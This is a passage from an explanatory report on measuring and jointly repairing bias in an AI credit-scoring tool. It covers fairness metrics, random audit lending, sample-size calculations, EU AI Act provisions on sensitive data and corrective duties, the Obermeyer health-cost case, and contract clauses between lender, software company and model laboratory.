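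| Approved borrowers who repay | 720 of 760 (95%) | 540 of 620 (87%) |

The error rates are equal, but the tool approves fewer people in group B, and those it approves default more often. The last row is a rough test of calibration because it shows whether approved borrowers are equally likely to repay in both groups. A stricter cut-off for B could raise its repayment rate from 87% to 95%, but the lender would then refuse more of B's good borrowers. A looser cut-off would bring the approval rates together but increase B's defaults. If groups repay at different rates, no tool can equalise error rates, approval rates and repayment among approved borrowers all at once.

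A well-known dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, arose from a conflict between two recognised definitions of fairness. Journalists at ProPublica called the software biased against Black defendants because its false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but were marked as likely to, was higher for them. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that its predictions that someone would reoffend were equally reliable for each race.

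A lender has good reason to give wrongful refusals the most weight, because they harm applicants. It should also check calibration, which can show that the tool misjudges a group's risk. However, a tool can pass this check if the high interest rates it sets cause the defaults it predicts. Selection rates are weaker evidence about fairness but are available immediately. The lender and the software company should agree on the measures before they see any results, or each may prefer whichever measure makes it look best. They should not adopt the four-fifths rule just because a supplier uses it. Lewicki and colleagues point out that hiring-software companies cite the rule to customers worldwide, although EU and UK law has no equivalent.

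*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) explains why two simple comparisons between groups can mislead a lender. Approval rates may differ because the groups' finances differ. Default rates among borrowers may differ even when the lender applies the same standard to everyone. If it approves every applicant with a default risk below 10%, and a larger share of one group's borrowers have a risk of 8% or 9%, that group will default more often.

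Coots and colleagues compared the profits on loans to different groups, reasoning that if interest rates match risk, loans to each group should earn about the same. Their data covered 79,251 loans made in 2019 through a large American online platform. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. The platform's risk estimates were probably poorly calibrated, too high for women and too low for Black borrowers, so women paid too much for the risk they posed. The platform withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers inferred this from a model they trained on the same information. Their profit figures cover only people who received loans, so they can't show whether the platform wrongly refused others.

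### A baseline, and a check after every change

To find out whether a gap is growing, the lender needs a baseline. It should record each group's results under the old procedure, if it has them, and again in the tool's first months. It should also record who applied, because a change in the mix of applicants can change approval rates.

The software company can separate these causes by keeping a fixed set of past applications, with names removed, and rescoring it after every retraining, change of instructions or new version of the laboratory's model. If one group's scores fall on the same applications, the tool has changed. If the scores hold steady while the group's approvals fall, the cause is probably the applicants, the loan officers or the lender's policy. Because a language model's answers vary, the company should score each application several times. Such tests are practical on a large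 scale, as pymetrics showed when it scored 939 past applicants with 495 of its models for Bommasani and colleagues.

In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. If both sexes' rates had halved, the gap would have narrowed only to about 3.3 points, so women's chances relative to men's seem to have improved, though Galdón-Clavell could not establish why. An auditor who looked only in 2017 would have reached a very different conclusion about the agency from one who looked only in 2022.

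### A source the system does not influence

Comparing the people in a system's records only with one another can't reveal who is missing. Galdón-Clavell compared the agency's candidates with an official labour-force survey and found that people aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce but were absent from the agency's data. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. A lender can similarly compare its applicants with the population of the district it serves.

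Credit reports are another outside source. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) uses them to track how refused applicants repaid other loans. More than 90% of the applicants in its sample had at least one loan on their report. But someone who repaid a small card balance might not have repaid a large loan, and people who can borrow elsewhere may be more likely to repay than those who can't.

People whom a shared tool has refused everywhere are also the least likely to get outside loans. Bommasani and colleagues found a similar pattern in hiring. Among people who applied for ten jobs through pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none, more than chance would predict.

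### Lending to a random few

The most direct way to learn how refused applicants would repay is to lend to some of them. In a *random audit sample*, the lender approves a small, randomly chosen share of the applicants it would have refused and records how they repay.

For example, the tool might give a group of seasonal workers an 85% chance of repaying, below the 90% cut-off, although 93% of them would repay. If the lender approves 100 of them at random and 93 repay, the true rate probably lies between 88% and 98%. That is enough to show that the tool underestimates them, but not that they belong above the cut-off. If the lender approves 400 and the same share repays, the range narrows to between 90.5% and 95.5%, which is enough to show both.

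Software should make the random choice, because an officer might pick the applicants who seem most reliable. As with the police patrols, the lender has to record each applicant's chance of selection so that it can weight the results.

Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would have accepted anyway. According to Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted normally. Monedo therefore had about 530 more bad loans than it would have had from as many ordinary approvals.

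In return, the lender could see how well its scoring models worked on everyone who applied. Kozodoi and colleagues measured how well a model ranked good borrowers above bad ones, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Estimates based only on accepted borrowers were typically wrong by 0.12. A statistical method that filled in likely outcomes for refused applicants was wrong by 0.01, and a lender can use it without making any risky loans. But the likely outcomes may come from the lender's existing scores, and could then repeat the mistake about seasonal workers that the lender wants to find. The study tested overall accuracy and did not test fairness between groups.

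A lender can reduce the cost of a random sample by limiting how often it lends below the cut-off and how far below it goes. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) develops this approach. The lender could also offer smaller loans, though these show less about how people would repay large ones. But a lender that stays close to the cut-off learns nothing about a group the tool has misjudged so badly that it falls far below.

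The main ethical objection to approving loans at random is that some borrowers will default, leaving them with debts and a damaged credit record, partly for the sake of the lender's research. It may also seem unfair that a lottery decides between two people with the same score. But these applicants asked for the loan, and refusing all of them because of an untested score harms those who would have repaid. Random approval seems defensible if the lender excludes anyone who plainly can't afford the payments, keeps the loans small, tells applicants that it sometimes approves people at random, treats those who fall behind leniently, and stops once it has enough data to evaluate the score.

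### How many people a test needs

Suppose a group's approval rate falls from 30% to 25%. The lender wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the test's *power*), and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The standard formula for the number of people needed is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.30 − 0.25)² ≈ 1,250

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% power. The lender needs about 1,250 members of the group before the fall and 1,250 after it. To detect a difference between two groups at a single point in time, it would need the same number from each.

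A small lender with 3,000 applicants a year, a tenth of them from the group, would take more than four years to collect 1,250 applicants from that group. If it compared two years with 300 of them in each, it could reliably detect only a much larger fall, from 30% to about 20%, and usually couldn't distinguish a fall to 25% from chance.

Showing that a gap is growing takes even more people, because both groups' rates are uncertain in both periods. If one group stays at 30% while the other falls from 30% to 25%, the lender needs about 2,570 people from each group in each period, or more than 10,000 in all.

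A software company with 20 such lenders would see 6,000 members of the group a year and could collect 1,250 in about ten weeks. But pooling the lenders' data helps only with faults they share. If approvals fall from 30% to 25% at one of the 20, the combined rate falls by a quarter of a percentage point. The company should compare groups within each lender and then average the differences. It should also treat a large gap at a single lender as a reason to look closer, even when the numbers are too small to prove anything.

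Frequent testing, by contrast, produces false alarms. A lender that makes 20 comparisons a month at the 5% level should expect about one a month even if its tool is perfectly fair. Bommasani and colleagues applied a standard correction for this, which reduced the share of jobs flagged as having a problem for Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%.

### What EU law allows when group data are missing

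All these tests require the lender to know who belongs to which group, and it often doesn't. In Barcelona, 24% of records had no gender. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had not stated their race. People who leave the question blank may differ from those who answer it, so results based only on those who answer could overstate or understate the bias.

Sex and age are ordinary personal data under the GDPR, and a European lender can usually start with them. Ethnicity, religion and health, however, are special-category data. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act, the subject of van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, but not deployers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, replaced it with a new Article 4a that also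 covers deployers and the providers of other AI systems and models. The use must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect the data, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
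- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Article 4a allows but does not require the lender to test for bias. It mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, so the legislators evidently had feedback loops in mind. According to the regulation's preamble, providers of high-risk systems should be able to use the article already, before their other duties begin.

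Because of the ban on sharing, the lender could not rely on Article 4a to send applicants' ethnicity to the software company, even though only the company serves enough lenders to detect a small gap. The lender could instead send totals, such as 310 applicants from a group and 78 approvals. Totals are enough for the calculations above, and the lender can keep them as a baseline after it deletes the personal records, provided no group is so small that someone could identify its members.

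Privacy advocates worry about the wider permission. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) lists sensitive data among the areas where the Omnibus weakens or complicates safeguards. While the law was still a proposal, the EU's data-protection bodies recommended a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards, the National Law Review reports. The worry is reasonable, since thieves could steal a lender's list of applicants' religions, or staff could misuse it. But without such data, neither the lender nor anyone who suspects it of bias can show whether it treats religious groups equally. A limited test under strict conditions seems better than keeping the data permanently or not testing.

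### Trusted third parties and estimated groups

A trusted third party, such as a statistics office or university, may already hold group data lawfully. The lender could send its decisions under code numbers to the third party, which could match them to its own records and return only totals, so the lender would never learn an applicant's ethnicity. Both sides would still need a legal basis for the matching, and there would be errors where people had moved house or were missing from the register, as recent immigrants often are.

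The other option is to estimate each person's group. American lenders generally may not collect applicants' race, so the platform that Coots and colleagues studied estimated it from surnames and places of residence, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The platform also guessed gender from first names. In the EU, an estimate of someone's ethnicity is probably sensitive data too, so estimating it would not avoid the conditions of Article 4a.

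Estimating which group people belong to tends to make gaps in approval rates look smaller. Suppose the lender approves 30% of group A and 20% of group B, and that 90% of the people the method labels A belong to A, while 80% of those it labels B belong to B. The measured approval rates will be 29% and 22%, so a gap of ten percentage points looks like seven. This assumes that the labelling mistakes are unrelated to creditworthiness. If the members of B whom the method mislabels are mostly wealthier people living in A's neighbourhoods, the measured gap could be too large.

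Coots and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis using each borrower's most likely group instead of the probabilities. That is reassuring about their calculations, but both versions rely on the same names. A lender could test the group estimates by asking a random sample of applicants to volunteer their group. If it found that the labels were 90% and 80% correct, it could calculate the true rates of 30% and 20% from the measured 29% and 22%.

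## Repairing a biased system jointly

Once tests show that a scoring tool treats a group unfairly, the lender and the software company need each other to fix it. The lender makes the decisions, keeps the repayment records and knows whom it refused. It can stop relying on the scores immediately, but it can't change how the tool calculates them. The software company can retrain the tool, rewrite its instructions and warn the other lenders that use it, but it doesn't know which applicants were refused a loan and can't contact them.

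Lewicki and colleagues warn that customers of AI services may be unable in practice to fix problems in systems they do not control. They also think removing all bias from an AI system is generally impossible, so the realistic aim is to reduce the harm as far as possible. The provider and the customer should therefore agree at the start how small a gap they would accept, so that they can tell when the repair is finished.

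### A health tool that used cost to measure need

American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of these tools at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider the others above the 55th percentile.

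Black patients at the threshold for automatic selection had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The tool did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, about equally well for both groups. Black patients at the median score went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they had more difficulty getting care and doctors treated them differently. Predicting cost accurately therefore led the tool to underestimate Black patients' need for care relative to white patients'.

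To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, identical except for the target:

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black share of its top 3% |
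|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The third model is better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones. A hospital that mainly wanted to save money might still prefer the first model, so the customer should have a say in the target even though the manufacturer sets it.

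The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer could evidently have found the fault alone, since its own data showed the bias, but the industry normally judged these tools by how well they predicted cost.

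The flaw was the choice of target. A feedback loop could also exist, because the programmes increase spending on primary care, so patients left out might have lower recorded costs and lower scores the next year. The researchers did not test this.

They planned to continue the work unpaid and include the improvements in a later version of the tool. There seems to be no public account of whether hospitals received that version. The 84% comes from a test on past data and doesn't measure any change in patients' care.

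Later research has made this kind of fault easier to find. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that identified cost as the biased target using data from only 1,024 patients, which is encouraging for small deployers. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses the same case to examine how the choice of risk factors matters as well as the target. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026), cost would have passed a conventional validity check because it is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. A lender could make the same mistake by testing its tool only against the target the tool already predicts.

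### The repair in eight steps

Suppose a random audit sample shows that 93% of seasonal workers would repay, but the tool estimates their average chance of repaying at 85%, and the lender's cut-off is 90%. The software company fine-tuned the model on loan officers' past decisions and also gives it examples of approved loans.

| Step | Who is responsible | In the lending example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pause | Lender for decisions, software company for retraining | Officers assess seasonal workers without seeing the score; the company saves the current version and cancels the next retraining |
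| 2. Find where the error enters | Software company, with the lender's records | The company rescores old applications, changing one thing at a time; the lender checks whether its own policy adds refusals |
| 3. Clean or reweight the data | Software company; the lender supplies outcomes | The company removes decisions that officers confirmed within seconds and adds repayment by randomly approved seasonal workers |
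| 4. Change the target, model or decision rule | Software company for the target and model, lender for the rule | The tool predicts repayment instead of an officer's approval; the lender drops a requirement of 12 months with one employer |
| 5. Test on data the system did not shape | Both | The company scores randomly approved borrowers whom it kept out of training, and the lender compares the scores with repayments |
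| 6. Notify other deployers | Software company; laboratory if its model is at fault | The company tells its 19 other lenders which versions are affected and how to check their own refusals |
| 7. Reconsider past decisions and compensate | Lender; the company rescores the files and pays its share | The lender invites refused seasonal workers to reapply and pays for losses they can show |
| 8. Monitor for return | Lender measures, software company compares lenders | Both review seasonal workers' scores, approvals and repayments every quarter and after each new version |

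The pause need not stop all lending, because stopping it all would harm applicants whom the tool treats fairly. But if the evidence points to unlawful discrimination, the AI Act requires the lender to suspend the tool. The company should keep a working copy of the faulty version, because it will need one to find the cause and identify the people affected.

For the second step, the company might take 500 old applications from seasonal workers and change "seasonal" to "permanent", but leave the income unchanged. If the average score rises from 85% to 92%, the tool is reacting to the type of job. The company then restores the wording and removes the past loans that it shows the model as examples. If the score rises to 91%, most of the error comes from those examples. Finally, it runs the original applications on the laboratory's previous model. If the score stays the same, the laboratory's latest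 update is not the cause.

The third step needs weights if some applicants were more likely than others to enter the audit sample. Suppose 1,000 seasonal workers score between 85% and 89%, and another 1,000 score between 80% and 84%. The lender approves one in five of the first group, and 192 of those 200 repay. It approves one in 20 of the second, and 45 of those 50 repay. A simple count gives a repayment rate of 94.8%, which is too high because the safer group is over-represented. If each borrower in the first group counts five times and each in the second counts 20 times, the rate is 93%. This weighting is a less wasteful version of the correction for police patrols.

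Testing is slow because the lender has to wait for borrowers to repay or default. The test also needs borrowers whose data the company did not use for retraining. If 400 seasonal workers received loans at random and the company retrains on half of them, it could estimate from the other 200 that the true repayment rate is between about 89.5% and 96.5%. That range is slightly too wide to show that the group belongs above the cut-off, so the company may need to combine samples from several lenders. Meanwhile, officers may have to assess seasonal workers without the score for a year or more.

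The other lenders should not have to wait that long for a warning. The company should send them a short notice with a temporary remedy as soon as it confirms the fault, and a fuller notice after the tests.

The seventh step is easy to leave out because it costs money and doesn't improve the tool. Suppose the lender refused 1,500 seasonal workers in two years and the repaired tool would approve 1,200 of them. Some of those 1,200 would have defaulted, but nobody can tell which, so the lender should offer all of them a new assessment. If an applicant borrowed €5,000 elsewhere for a year at 14% instead of the lender's 9%, and repaid it at the end, the refusal cost her €250. The loss is harder to value for someone who gave up a job because he could not buy a van. A lender that deleted its logs after the legal minimum of six months may be unable to identify most of these people, and would have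 to publish an invitation to be reassessed instead.

Checking whether the bias has returned is harder when the group is ethnic or religious, because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* requires the lender to delete sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. The lender could reasonably argue that the correction is not complete until a follow-up test confirms it, and set a retention period long enough for that test. After that period, it must justify any new collection of sensitive data.

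### Why a repair by one party fails

Suppose the lender acts alone and lowers its cut-off from 90% to 85% for everyone. It accepts 100 more seasonal workers, 93 of whom repay. It also accepts 400 other applicants whom the tool had scored correctly, 348 of whom repay. Overall, 441 of the 500 repay, or 88.2%. This is below the lender's 90% standard, so the lender may wrongly conclude that the old cut-off was right for everybody.

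A lower cut-off for seasonal workers alone would avoid this problem. But separate cut-offs by sex or ethnicity could be unlawful discrimination, and the 19 other lenders would still refuse seasonal workers. The lender also shouldn't alter the tool, because a substantial modification would make the lender its legal provider.

If the software company acts alone, it may use another lender's data to raise seasonal workers' scores to 93% without changing anything for this lender's applicants, because the lender's own policy would still reject anyone with less than 12 months in the same job. The lender's records would still contain no seasonal borrowers, so retraining on them later could bring back the old estimate. The company also could not compensate the rejected applicants, since it doesn't know who they are.

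The health case offers some evidence about one-sided repair. Doctors could see information from patients' records before deciding whom to enrol, so in principle they could have corrected the scores. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have given 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, and the doctors, like a loan officer who has received no warning, presumably did not know about the bias.

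### What the AI Act asks of the provider

The two articles of the AI Act that deal most directly with repair apply to the credit-scoring tool from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*.

Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to develop these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. Providers must also address any such feedback loop with suitable measures.

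The software company may not have to follow this rule if it retrains the tool once a year and then releases a fixed version. Nolte, Rateike and Finck read the clause as covering systems that learn while in use (*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). It does not expressly cover loops in which a company retrains the model separately, though these may fall under Article 15(1), which requires consistent accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. Annual retraining can repeat the same error more slowly, so the distinction makes no difference to a refused applicant. The tool might still count as a learning system if its code automatically adds each month's approved loans to the examples it shows the model, even though the model's weights never change.

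Article 15 also requires the provider to state in the instructions for use how accurate the tool is and how the provider measured this. This helps only if the measure is a good one. The health tool's manufacturer, for example, could truthfully have reported that the tool forecast costs accurately. A lender should therefore check what the tool predicts before considering its accuracy.

Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, if the software company has reason to think that its tool does not meet the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. It must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, deployers. It cannot wait for proof, or quietly repair the tool only for the lender that complained. If the fault endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must also investigate the causes at once with the lender that reported it, and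 inform the authorities.

These duties leave parts of the repair uncovered. Article 20 applies when a system breaks the Act's requirements, and it is uncertain whether low scores for seasonal workers, who are not in themselves a legally protected group, would count as a breach. The article does not mention people the system has already harmed, so they must rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination. Article 26, in the European Commission's text, requires the lender to cooperate with authorities but includes no equally general duty to help the software company investigate, so the contract needs to create one.

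### Clauses that make cooperation workable

A data-sharing clause should require the lender to send repayment outcomes every quarter, with code numbers instead of names, and to mark which borrowers it approved at random and with what probability. For sensitive data, the company can send its test program to the lender, which runs it and returns only totals.

Both the lender and the company need deadlines for giving notice. The lender might have five working days to report a gap above the agreed size, and the company two working days to warn its other lenders after it confirms a fault. The company also needs notice from the laboratory before a model changes, for example 30 days, and access to the old model for, say, 90 days afterwards. Without the old model, the company cannot tell whether the update caused the problem.

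The lender should have the right to submit test applications for free and to see the results of the company's own tests. The company needs a similar right from the laboratory. It should also tell the laboratory before running a large test, because thousands of nearly identical applications could look like an attempt to copy the model and lead the laboratory to suspend the company's access during the repair.

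The parties are most likely to disagree about costs. It seems fair for the party that introduced the error to pay for the correction and compensation, but they may not know which party that is for months. They can agree to each pay for their own work at first and divide the costs once they have found the cause.

The audit sample is different because all the lenders benefit from it. If one lender makes 400 random loans of €2,000 and the tool's 85% estimate is right, 60 borrowers default and the lender loses up to €120,000. Each lender would rather another took that risk, so perhaps none will. If 20 lenders split the loss, each loses at most €6,000, which the software company could collect as part of its fee.

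### Liability, secrecy and distance

Suppliers often disclaim responsibility for what their services do in their standard terms. If the software company does this, the lender pays for a fault it could not see, and the company has less reason to look for one. Fear of claims also discourages the company from warning lenders, since a notice to 19 lenders may lead to 19 demands for money. The contract can bar both parties from treating a prompt report of bias as an admission of fault. Such a clause cannot bind the applicants, who keep their own claims, but it removes one reason for the companies not to report bias to each other.

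The software company can reduce the problem of trade secrets by carrying out the tests in step two itself and reporting the results without revealing its code. CERRE proposes that the way information is shared should depend on how sensitive it is. A supplier would publish general facts about its product, share performance figures under a confidentiality agreement, and show the most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted third party, which would check it. CERRE acknowledges that the Act provides no separate legal basis for this last form of disclosure.

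The trade secrets paragraph in the European Commission's text of Article 25 is also oddly worded, because it refers to the duties of earlier providers and product manufacturers but not to the written agreements between a provider and its suppliers. CERRE relies on the Act's preamble for those agreements. A laboratory will no doubt claim protection anyway, so the agreement should list what the laboratory must disclose.

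Distance along the supply chain is harder to overcome. The lender has no contract with the laboratory, and the software company may have none either if it buys the model through a reseller. A provider cannot sign an agreement with a supplier it cannot identify. CERRE therefore recommends that each company obtain the information it needs from its own supplier, under their existing contract. This is practical, but a single weak contract would stop the information from getting through, and CERRE accepts that the Act contains little about relationships further up the chain.

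CERRE would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. It worries that broad duties could flood suppliers with requests or lead them to withdraw their products from sensitive uses. Those risks are real, but under this proposal a laboratory that sold ordinary API access could argue that its contract never concerned credit scoring. CERRE would still apply the duty to a supplier that had marketed its model for such uses or knowingly accepted them, but proving that could take longer than the repair. The software company should name the scoring tool in its contract with the laboratory to avoid this argument. CERRE published the paper in a series that had support or input from companies including Microsoft, a large supplier with an interest in narrow duties, although the author alone is responsible for the paper's conclusions.

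Research on incident governance starts from the harm rather than the contracts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* proposes common monitoring guidelines and a reporting template. If 20 lenders used the same template to describe the same fault, the software company could recognise it sooner. The paper also notes that AI lacks a widely adopted system for recording near misses, which some other high-risk fields have. In lending, a near miss might be a biased version that the company caught in testing. The other lenders and the laboratory could learn from it even though it harmed nobody.

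One of the paper's open questions is how to count a failure that occurs in many separate deployments of the same model. To manage a repair, the software company would do best to record one fault with 20 deployments. It could then track each lender's progress separately and keep the case open until the last lender had reviewed its past refusals.
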